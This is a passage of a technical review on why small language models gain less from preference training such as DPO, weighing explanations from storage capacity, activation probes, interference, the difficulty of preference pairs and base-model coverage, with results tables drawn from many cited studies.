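| Random strings | 3.6 | 1.8 billion | 30,000 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 1 billion | 17,000 |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 500 million | 8,300 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 390 million | 6,500 |
| Biographies, model compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 350 million | 5,800 |

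By all of these estimates, even a small model has far more capacity than it needs to store the labels. The estimates assume many repetitions, whereas preference training usually shows a model each pair only a few times. But if a model has seen a pair too few times to remember it, the model needs more training, whatever its size.

A small model's storage is probably already full, but so is a large model's. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters that was pretrained on about 7 terabytes of data but, at 3.6 bits per parameter, could memorise only about 3.6 gigabytes. Any new information therefore has to displace something, and the 60,000 bits amount to 0.006% of a small model's billion bits. If displacing so little does damage, the cause is what the training happens to overwrite, as the interference claim holds.

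A better reply is that the model also trains on the responses, which contain far more information than the labels. Suppose that each response has 250 tokens and that each token carries 2 bits the model could not have predicted. The responses in 60,000 pairs then contain 60 million bits, a thousand times as much as the labels. At 2 bits of storage per parameter, this would take up 6% of a 500-million-parameter model's storage but only 0.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's. This is a real difference between sizes, and it is about the best case for the storage claim.

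However, DPO does not require the model to memorise the texts. Learning a general tendency towards better answers lowers the loss as well as memorising them does. Small models also seem able to fit their preference pairs, as the 100-million-parameter model in *MedLLM* did.

A useful change in behaviour can be stored in very little space. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, while adjusting only 13 numbers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers hold 208 bits. The rewards carried at most 90,000 bits (one right-or-wrong verdict for each of four attempts at 7,500 problems, over three passes), similar to what 60,000 preference labels could carry.

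SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues think this is because an example answer does not show which of its features matter, so the model has to absorb relevant and irrelevant details alike. With rewards, the model keeps writing new answers, and accidental features cancel out because they do not correlate with success. DPO is in between. It has labels, but its responses are fixed, so an accidental feature of the chosen ones recurs on every pass. If DPO is closer to SFT in this respect, the model may absorb far more than 208 bits, though no more than the roughly 60 million in the texts.

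### Do small models register the difference?

A model could have plenty of storage and still be unable to tell a good response from a slightly worse one. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) looked for this difference inside models from three families by recording their activations on chosen and rejected responses.

In a test of one of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with many different cultural backgrounds, the average activations for chosen and rejected responses were clearly different even in the base model. The base model's activations therefore already contain some information about which responses people prefer. Alignment training can weaken this signal. In the aligned version, the two averages were closer together, apparently because the model had been tuned to other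 people's preferences.

The two averages were far apart, but most of the individual responses overlapped, so a more useful measure is how often the activations lead to the right choice. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, on about 500 labelled pairs and tested it on new ones. They also asked instruction-tuned models directly which response was better. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each approach picked the chosen response. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset from Bai and colleagues, and the other two are also public preference datasets.

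| Model | HH-RLHF, probe | HH-RLHF, asked | UltraFeedback, probe | UltraFeedback, asked | Nectar, probe | Nectar, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 57.7 | 49.6 | 62.1 | 50.2 | 75.3 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | – | 48.2 | – | 50.0 | – | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 | 48.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 | 79.0 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 | 51.2 | 62.6 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | – | 47.2 | – | 71.2 | – | 89.9 |

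The probes did about equally well on models with 0.6, 3 and 4 billion parameters, differing by at most four points. On HH-RLHF, they were not far below the 63% agreement between people. But when prompted directly, the two smallest models did no better than chance, and automatically rewriting the prompt hardly changed the result for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The small models contain the information but do not use it when they answer, a problem that training can in principle fix.

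This counts against a strong version of the representation claim, in which small models cannot register preferences at all. It is weaker evidence about fine distinctions, because an average over a dataset includes many easy pairs. On HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the probe's errors were concentrated on pairs of similar length, so some of what it picks up may be length rather than quality. On UltraFeedback, the 14-billion-parameter model chose correctly 71.2% of the time when asked, compared with 62.1% for the probe on the smallest model, so the large model can evidently tell apart some pairs that this probe cannot. Part of that gap may be due to the probe's simplicity. On Nectar, fine-tuning the smallest model as a classifier on the same 500 pairs raised its accuracy from 75.3% to 85.5%, although on UltraFeedback the classifier did worse than the probe.

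Galatolo and Beloucif then labeled 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF with each model's own probe and trained the model on them with DPO. Another language model compared the results with the SFT checkpoints. Qwen3 0.6B won 37% of its comparisons and lost 22%, while Qwen3 14B won 71% and lost 19%. The rest were ties. Label quality could have differed little between the models, since their probes were right only 57–62% of the time on this dataset. Something other than the signal in the activations must therefore have limited the smaller model's gain. One possible cause is the training settings, since both sizes used the same learning rate.

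### Changing one behaviour without disturbing others

The best support for the interference claim within preference learning comes from Bai and colleagues' reward models. They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, two goals that often conflict. For example, the most complete answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. When Bai and colleagues mixed the two kinds, larger reward models did better on both, and their performance depended much less on the proportions of the mixture.

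Interference would produce this pattern, in which a small model gets worse at one goal as it improves on the other, while a large model can avoid that tradeoff. Bai and colleagues also point to earlier research in which larger models were much less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on new ones. They expect that this partly explains why RLHF did not lower their large models' benchmark scores.

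The reward-model result could have another explanation, though. To satisfy both goals, a model has to recognise which requests are harmful, and a model that is better at this will do better on both kinds of data even if it has no more room to change. In that case, the small models would do worse because they represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests less well. These models also only scored responses, and a model that has to write them may behave differently.

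Another way to test the claim is to measure how many parameters training needs to adjust. If a few adjustments are enough, many different changes to the model would produce the new behaviour, and some of them should leave its other abilities alone. This number is called the intrinsic dimension of a task, which is the smallest number of independent directions in which training must be able to move a model to reach a good solution. Li and colleagues measured it in 2018, and Aghajanyan and colleagues used it in 2020 to explain why fine-tuning works so well on language models.

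Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues pushed the idea to its limit with the method behind the 13-number experiment. They froze each weight matrix $W$ and added a correction:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the main directions in which $W$ already acts, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one.

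With this method, larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to get within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance. The table shows results for three models, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The last two columns are shares of the gain from full fine-tuning, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Score before training | Gain from full fine-tuning | Share of gain with about 200–250 numbers | Share of gain with about 400–500 numbers |
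|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 15.3 | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 14.9 | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 22.3 | 29% | 70% |

The first two rows differ in the direction the capacity explanation predicts. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 504 numbers to get about as far as the 7-billion-parameter model got with 196. But it has 3 billion parameters to choose from, so needing a few hundred more is hardly a constraint. With full fine-tuning, which Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues used as a comparison, the smaller model gained slightly more than the larger one (15.3 points against 14.9).

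Factors besides size also strongly affect how many numbers a model needs to adjust. The mathematics version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which had different prior training, recovered only 29% of its gain with 196 adjustable numbers, much less than the 3-billion-parameter model did with 252. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that the models already had the knowledge needed for the problems and that training mainly changed their style, for example by making their answers longer. On that view, how much a model has to change depends on what it learned in pretraining.

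All of these results come from mathematical problems with a reward for the exact right answer, not from preferences, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that they may not extend to fields such as creative writing. Preference alignment may require larger changes, because a preference label is noisier than a correct answer and "better" can mean many things at once. The models were also tested only on mathematics, so the tests would not show whether a model that gained 15 points there had lost some of its ability to write a letter or recall a date. The interference claim concerns whether small models suffer more from such losses. The most direct evidence on this is still the alignment tax that Bai and colleagues found in their smaller models after RLHF with a very weak drift penalty.

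## The view that many preference pairs are too hard for small models

A small model might learn well from most preference pairs and fail only on the hard ones. Some pairs contrast a clear answer with a rambling one, while others contrast a correct long sum or translation from Japanese with an incorrect one. On this view, each model can learn from pairs up to some level of difficulty, which rises with model size, and harder pairs make it worse. When a small model and a large one train on the same dataset, more of the pairs therefore harm the small model, and it gains less.

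This view is easier to test than the claims about storage and representation because it predicts what happens when researchers remove preference pairs. Removing the hardest pairs should help, the best number to remove should be higher for small models than for large ones, and the difference in gains between model sizes should then shrink.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for this view. Gao, Li and colleagues are a different team from Gao, Wan and colleagues.

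### Held-out loss as a measure of difficulty

Gao, Li and colleagues begin with a measure they call the learned step. They train a model with DPO and test it during training on pairs outside its training data. A pair's learned step is the point after which the DPO margin (beta times the difference between the two log-ratios) stays above 0.4, which corresponds to a modelled preference of 60% for the chosen response. At their usual beta of 0.01, the log-ratios have to differ by 40 to reach that margin.

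Researchers trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters ten times each, on different random subsets of UltraFeedback, and recorded the learned steps of 300 held-out pairs, which ranged from 1 to 948. Ranked by learned step, the pairs came in much the same order from run to run, and the order was similar across models. Something about a pair therefore consistently gives it an early or late learned step. The stable order does not show whether the cause is difficulty or something else, such as a wrong label, which would also persist from run to run.

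Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which takes too long for a whole dataset. Gao, Li and colleagues therefore use a faster measure, the held-out loss. They train a model on half of the pairs and compute its DPO loss on the other half. The average held-out loss and average learned step correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 in each of the four models. A held-out loss above 0.69, the value before any training, means the model leans towards the rejected response even after learning from other pairs.

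### Training from easy to hard

In their main experiment, Gao, Li and colleagues trained SFT versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs, and on DPO-MIX-7K, which has about 7,000. They used all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easiest to hardest, or only the easiest pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of DPO-MIX-7K) in random order. A reward model judged the AlpacaEval answers in place of GPT-4 Turbo.

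When models trained on pairs sorted from easy to hard, their win rate rose at first, then fell once they reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Models trained only on the easy pairs did about equally well whether the pairs were sorted or in random order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the other two versions, so the choice of learning rate did not favour the new method.

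They then repeated the easy-to-hard training on DPO-MIX-7K with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, ten runs per size. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of pairs used and took its peak as the best cut-off.

| Model | Best share of pairs | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64% | 4,500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 5,000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 5,700 |

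The cut-off moves in the predicted direction, though not by much. A model almost five times as large could use about 28% more pairs. The peak of a parabola is also hard to locate precisely, because the curve is nearly flat there. The results cover one model family and one small dataset, and the smallest model is at the upper end of what counts as small. If the trend of about 8 percentage points per doubling in model size held for smaller models, one with 500 million parameters would do best with about 43% of the pairs, but this is an extrapolation.

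### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Selective DPO, which uses six extra models to score the pairs. They call these "reference models", but the six are separate from the frozen reference model in the DPO loss.

1. **Train the scoring models.** Split the dataset randomly into two halves and train a copy of the SFT model on each half with DPO. Do this for three different splits, which gives six models.
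2. **Rank the pairs.** Compute each pair's loss under the three models that did not train on it, take the average and sort the pairs from low to high.
3. **Keep the easiest share.** For UltraFeedback, this is the half with the lowest loss.
4. **Train the final model.** Start again from the SFT checkpoint and run DPO on the remaining pairs, from easy to hard.

Training the six models takes as much computation as three passes over the full dataset, and the final run adds half a pass. A hypothetical example with five pairs shows how the cut-off works.

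| Pair | How the responses differ | Held-out loss, small model | Held-out loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The rejected one rambles | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| B | The rejected one answers half the question | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| C | The rejected one has a wrong date | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| D | The rejected one gets a long sum wrong | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| E | The labels are the wrong way round | 1.31 | 1.60 |

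The small model has a cut-off of 60%, so it trains on A, B and C. The larger model's cut-off is 80%, so it also trains on D. On D, the small model still favours the wrong sum, while the larger model has learned enough from other pairs to favour the right one. Neither model should train on E, because it is an error rather than a difficult example.

Selective DPO clearly outperformed ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback in the published comparison. The table gives win rates in per cent and MT-Bench scores. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 demanding prompts.

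| Measure | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 12.5 | 28.9 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 15.1 | 27.1 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 24.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

The DPO scores come from an earlier paper, so the two methods may differ in more than the choice of pairs. Gao, Li and colleagues also acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses.

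An independent rerun was much less favourable to Selective DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with DPO in five settings, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Selective DPO's length-corrected win rate was less than a point higher than DPO's in two settings and lower in the other three. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the raw win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the corrected rate fell from 9.4% to 8.9%, so the apparent gain was probably due to length. In one setting the corrected rate fell from 19.5% to 3.3%, which looks like a failed run. Pang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. Even so, the original paper's large gains do not seem robust.

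### Hard pairs or wrong labels?

Researchers who work on noisy data interpret high loss differently, as a sign that the label may be bad. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), they often clean a dataset by keeping the examples with low loss, because models fit clean patterns before they memorise errors. On this interpretation, Selective DPO would work because it removes bad labels.

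Gao, Li and colleagues tried to rule out label noise. They sorted DPO-MIX-7K by held-out loss, flipped the labels of the hardest 40% and trained Mistral-7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause.

However, flipping every label helps only if most of them are wrong. If 30% are wrong, flipping them all makes 70% wrong. In the five-pair example, the hardest 40% for the small model are D and E, and flipping both fixes E's label but makes D's wrong. Flipping also can't fix ambiguous pairs, where neither label is right. The test therefore rules out a hard group in which most labels are wrong, but the result is equally consistent with one in which a substantial minority are.

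A more careful version flipped only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's rankings. This raised the length-corrected win rate of ordinary DPO from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B, far less than Selective DPO did. These small gains are better evidence against the noise explanation, although the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the reward model identifies labeling errors.

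Gao, Li and colleagues also considered whether the hard pairs are just unlike the rest, so that a model forgets what it learned earlier when it reaches them. Mixing some randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help, and neither a higher nor a lower learning rate prevented or delayed the decline. But they ran these checks, like the first flipping test, on one 7-billion-parameter model and the cleaner of their two datasets. As we would expect if noise were the cause, the decline was larger on UltraFeedback, which they say contains mislabelled pairs.

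The examples from Gao, Li and colleagues suggest that the hard group contains both demanding tasks and labelling errors. Around the 60% mark in the ranking, the labels were correct and the tasks demanding, such as adding a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the very end, some labels looked wrong. One prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response gives the punctuated line, while the chosen one adds an unrequested description of the coast. The researchers describe the hardest pairs as likely to be mislabelled, different in style from the rest or conceptually complex. They show only three pairs at each level, so the proportions are unknown.

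Some of the discarded pairs also appear to have been useful. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. When Gao, Li and colleagues kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the score rose to 28.6%. They attribute the drop partly to the loss of mathematical examples and partly to answers in the wrong format.

The shift in the cut-off with model size is the hardest result to explain with noise alone, since a wrong label is wrong for a model of any size. But a larger model may also rank the pairs better. If it ranks the wrongly labelled pairs last, it can discard them and lose few good pairs, while a small model's ranking mixes them with correct pairs that it finds hard. When Gao, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using the ranking from a 3-billion-parameter one, the larger model benefited only somewhat less than it did from its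 own ranking, so the two sizes share much of the ranking.

A better test would separate correct but difficult pairs from mislabelled ones before any filtering. Methods for this exist outside preference learning, such as Confidence Tracking, a baseline in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026). If the cut-off still rose with model size once the mislabelled pairs were removed, that would be much stronger evidence for the capacity explanation.

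### Models below 3 billion parameters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, studied genuinely small models. They measure the influence of a training pair $d$, which is roughly how much a training step on that pair would also improve the model on a separate validation set:

$$\mathrm{IF}(d)\approx\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(d)$$

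The two gradients measure how the loss on the validation pairs and the loss on the training pair change with the model's parameters. Learning from the pair lowers the validation loss if the gradients point the same way and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by influence, split them into thirds and continued training Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B on each third. The middle third worked best. The models trained on the most influential third overfitted to a narrow group of pairs. Training on the least influential third reduced the training loss, but the models came to prefer the rejected responses in a separate set of test pairs.

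That last result fits poorly with the idea that these pairs are too hard. The small models could fit them, but what they learned led them toward the wrong response in other pairs, as one would expect if the labels were wrong or inconsistent. But this is partly due to how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs, since low influence means that training on a pair tends to worsen results on the validation set.

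Computing influence exactly took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues developed a shortcut that takes five minutes. It keeps pairs in the middle range on two measures: the DPO margin, and the fall in a pair's loss when the model trains on the validation set instead. They tested it on three Pythia models and two 8-billion-parameter models. The table shows judged scores out of 10 on UltraFeedback test prompts and each model's gain over its own SFT checkpoint.

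| Model | Score after SFT | Gain, all pairs | Gain, selected pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.56 | +0.25 | +0.74 | 56% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.50 | +0.20 | +0.73 | 52% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3.94 | +0.66 | +0.96 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | +2.17 | +2.94 | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.97 | +0.67 | +1.08 | 64% |

Within the Pythia family, selecting pairs narrowed the gap in gains between the smallest and largest models from 0.41 points to 0.22, and from 0.30 to 0.12 on AlpacaEval questions. This comparison of gains across sizes before and after filtering is the best support for the view that unsuitable pairs hold small models back. However, the selection had an advantage over ordinary training because it used 12,227 validation pairs that the full-data runs did not.

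Unlike the best cut-offs for Qwen2.5, the share of pairs kept does not rise steadily with model size. The two measures are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues drop pairs at both ends of the range. Still, the 410-million-parameter model did well with 56% of the pairs, a larger share than the 1.4-billion-parameter model kept.

Much of the benefit also came without matching the pairs to the model. Zhang and colleagues filtered the same data with an external reward model, whose scores don't depend on the model being trained. The next table shows length-corrected win rates against each model's own SFT version, in per cent.

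| Model | All pairs | Random selection | Reward-model filter | Model-specific selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 75.3 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.9 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 78.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 70.5 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 79.6 |

Random selection made little difference, so the improvement does not come from training on fewer pairs. The external filter alone produced 39% to 57% of the improvement, and that part is easier to explain by the general quality of the pairs than by the limits of a particular model. The rest seems to depend on the model, and Zhang and colleagues found that the selected pairs overlapped more between models in the Pythia family than between models from different families.

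### Other ways to define difficulty

Qi, Xu and Jin reached the opposite conclusion from Gao, Li and colleagues. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), they used an already aligned 8-billion-parameter model to compute the DPO margin of each pair and kept the 10% with the smallest margins. Selective DPO would discard these pairs first if the two methods ranked pairs the same way. On three of four datasets, training another 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on this tenth gave a length-corrected win rate at least as high as training on the full data. On the fourth, UltraFeedback, the win rate was 18.41%, compared with 18.44% for the full data.

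The argument for training on hard pairs is that they produce the largest updates, since the size of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. A hard pair therefore offers the most to learn if its label is correct, but it also does the most damage if the label is wrong. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) warns that pairs on which the model strongly contradicts the label may be annotation errors. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, favouring close pairs only when the responses are good.

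Qi and colleagues also trained a reward model with about 2 billion parameters. It was more accurate when trained on the hardest 10% of the pairs than on a random 10% on all four datasets, for example 73.3% against 70.2% on UltraFeedback. So a small model can learn something from pairs that are hard for a much larger one, at least when it only has to judge responses. Qi and colleagues report that their method also outperforms Selective DPO, but they limited both methods to 10% of the data, far less than the half that Gao, Li and colleagues keep.

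Pang and colleagues define a hard pair as one whose two responses received nearly equal ratings. This differs from having a high held-out loss, since Gao, Li and colleagues found that rating gaps barely distinguish low-loss pairs from high-loss ones. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the easy pairs, then with SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 hardest. Its length-corrected win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on all the pairs. The model could evidently learn from the chosen responses in the hard pairs, so the problem was in learning from their comparison with the rejected ones. The benefit disappeared when Pang and colleagues treated a larger share of the pairs as hard.

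In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), Xiao, Kim and colleagues measured the difficulty of prompts instead of pairs. They had a model answer each prompt ten times and averaged the reward-model scores, treating prompts with low averages as hard. They then built preference pairs from the model's best and worst answers and ran DPO on either the hardest quarter of the prompts or an equal number of easier ones. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

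| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

The hard prompts still helped every model, but they helped the first two less than the easier prompts did. Those two models did better when trained on only the easiest 30% of the prompts than on all of them. Using higher-quality chosen responses for the hard prompts, including some from a 70-billion-parameter model, did not improve the results, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model's capacity is the limit.

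But capacity here cannot mean the number of parameters. The Tulu model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, yet hard prompts clearly hurt only one of them. The two models differ in the training they received before DPO.

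## The view that the base model lacks the needed ability

Preference alignment may mostly make a model more likely to give the better of the responses it can already write. If so, training has few good answers to reinforce in a model that seldom writes them. On this view, small models gain less because their base models tend to be weaker, and parameter count matters only through its effect on what a model learned in pretraining.

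Models of equal size can differ greatly in ability. *MedLLM* tested four 7-billion-parameter models on MedQA, a set of four-option medical licensing questions, and their scores ranged from 21.0% to 42.5%. A limit set by parameter count should affect all models of a given size in much the same way, whereas a lack of ability should affect only those whose earlier training failed to develop it, and better training could correct it. Some of the DPO results above fit the lack-of-ability explanation, since models of the same size differed in how much they gained and in whether hard prompts hurt them.

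### How much there is to select

The formula behind DPO shows that ideal training only reweights the reference model's responses. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability after training, however good it is.

Suppose every response to a prompt is either good or bad, a good one earns 0.3 more reward, and beta is 0.1. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of a good response by $e^{0.3/0.1}=e^{3}$, or about 20, whatever those odds were before training.

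| Good responses before training | Good responses after training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one in a thousand) | 2% | 2 |
| 1% | 17% | 16 |
| 18% | 82% | 64 |
| 50% (one in two) | 95% | 45 |
| 99% | 99.95% | 1 |

A model that is right half the time improves at once, while one that is right one time in a thousand remains nearly useless. The model's size and the quality of the training signal are the same in every row. The gain shrinks again when the base model is already right nearly all the time, so a stronger base model does not always gain more. On an easy task, a small model might start near the middle of the table and gain more than a large one that starts near the bottom.

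In practice, training can approach this ideal only through the responses in its data. Suppose developers build 60,000 preference pairs from the model's own responses. If half of its responses are good, about 30,000 pairs will contain one good and one bad response. If one in a thousand is good, only about 120 pairs will.

The case exaggerates the problem by treating responses as either good or bad. In practice, comparing two poor answers can teach a model to write the better one. Public datasets also contain good responses from other models, so DPO can train a model on answers it would almost never write. But this may not be enough, because making a response 7.4 times as likely, as in the earlier DPO example, raises a probability of one in a million to only about seven in a million.

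*The Coverage Principle* (2025) turns this idea into a theory based on coverage, the probability that a pretrained model puts on high-quality responses. It argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of later training and of best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the best. In the invented case, a 99% chance of at least one good response requires 7 samples if half of the responses are good, but about 4,600 if only one in a thousand is good. According to the paper, pretraining loss can also predict later performance poorly, so two base models that predict text equally well may respond differently to alignment.

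However, the base model's initial coverage may not fully determine the result of training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out that best-of-N always samples from the base model, whereas reinforcement learning samples from a model that keeps changing. Good responses could become rarer during training.

### Signs of selection in preference training

There is some evidence that alignment works by selection. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, given a suitable prompt, write answers very similar to those of their aligned versions. These base models could therefore produce much of the aligned behaviour before any alignment training. But the smallest Llama 2 model has 7 billion parameters, so the result does not show whether weaker base models lack this ability.

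*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested whether DPO changes which of two responses a model is more likely to produce. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B three times each on Anthropic's human preference data. DPO rarely corrected pairs that a model had ranked incorrectly. It mostly widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly, and ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

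The same pattern appears in the July 2026 study of *MedLLM*, the medical model with 100 million parameters. The researchers paired the correct answer to each exam question with each wrong one and ran DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The average difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers rose 5.2-fold, from 0.1037 to 0.5403, but accuracy changed much less. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation of the DPO result over three random seeds.

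| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | Change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 33.9 | 34.9 | +1.0 | 0.6 |
| MedQA (US licensing questions) | 26.6 | 28.1 | +1.5 | 1.0 |
| PubMedQA (questions about a supplied abstract) | 57.9 | 58.2 | +0.3 | 1.8 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 29.7 | 32.4 | +2.7 | 1.0 |
| Average | 37.0 | 38.4 | +1.4 | – |

The MMLU row is uncertain, because the text of the paper describes the change as a slight fall.

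*MedLLM* attributes the small gains to missing knowledge, and an earlier stage of the same project supports this. Continued pretraining on medical text cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about half, but its average accuracy on three benchmarks rose only from 29.9% to 30.0%. The model had apparently learned the style of medical writing without learning many facts it could use. Preferences between answers will not help much if the model lacks the knowledge to tell which one is true.

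The DPO result is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears, for two reasons. First, if missing facts were the main obstacle, DPO should have helped most on PubMedQA, where the supplied abstract contains the relevant information. It helped least there, although the noise is large enough to hide a real gain. Second, the training was mild. At a margin of 0.54, a correct answer is only about 1.7 times as likely as an incorrect one, up from 1.1 times. On held-out MedMCQA pairs, the DPO loss fell only from 0.69 to 0.66, and the last checkpoint was the best. Longer training or a different learning rate might have changed more answers.

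### Emulated fine-tuning

If pretraining supplies the ability and later training mostly selects, it should be possible to take the two from different models. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tried this with a method they call emulated fine-tuning. They measure how fine-tuning changed a small model's probabilities and apply that change to a large base model, without training the large model at all. For each next token $y_t$, after the prompt and the text so far,

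$$\log\tilde\pi(y_t)=\log\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)+\Big[\log\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y_t)-\log\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)\Big]-\log Z$$

The term in brackets measures how fine-tuning changed the small model. It is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, computed one token at a time. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Both base models tend to answer with the year of his birth instead of the place. Fine-tuning has taught the small model to name a place, but it lacks the knowledge to pick the right one. The probabilities below are invented.

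| Next word | Large base | Small base | Small, fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Boston | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 1955 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning the small model made each city 2.25 times as likely and the year one-sixth as likely. Applying the same factors to the large base model raises the probability of Paris from 0.30 to 0.75, because the large model already gave Paris a higher probability than Boston.

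The method can also do the reverse and add a large model's fine-tuning change to a small base model. Mitchell and colleagues tested both combinations in the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the large ones had between 33 and 180 billion. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 everyday prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

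Adding a small model's fine-tuning change to a large base model mainly improved factual accuracy, closing nearly 70% of the factuality gap between the small and large fine-tuned models. Adding a large model's fine-tuning change to a small base model mainly improved helpfulness, which GPT-4 estimated as the probability that a critical user would be satisfied.

The result for facts fits the selection view, since a model can only favour facts it has. The result for helpfulness is harder to reconcile with that view. The small base models evidently could write more helpful answers, because they did so when a larger model's change steered them. They lacked a good enough change of their own. One possible reply is that the large model's change carries some of that model's ability. At each token, the change depends on how the large model processes the prompt and the answer so far, so the small base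 model is no longer choosing by itself.

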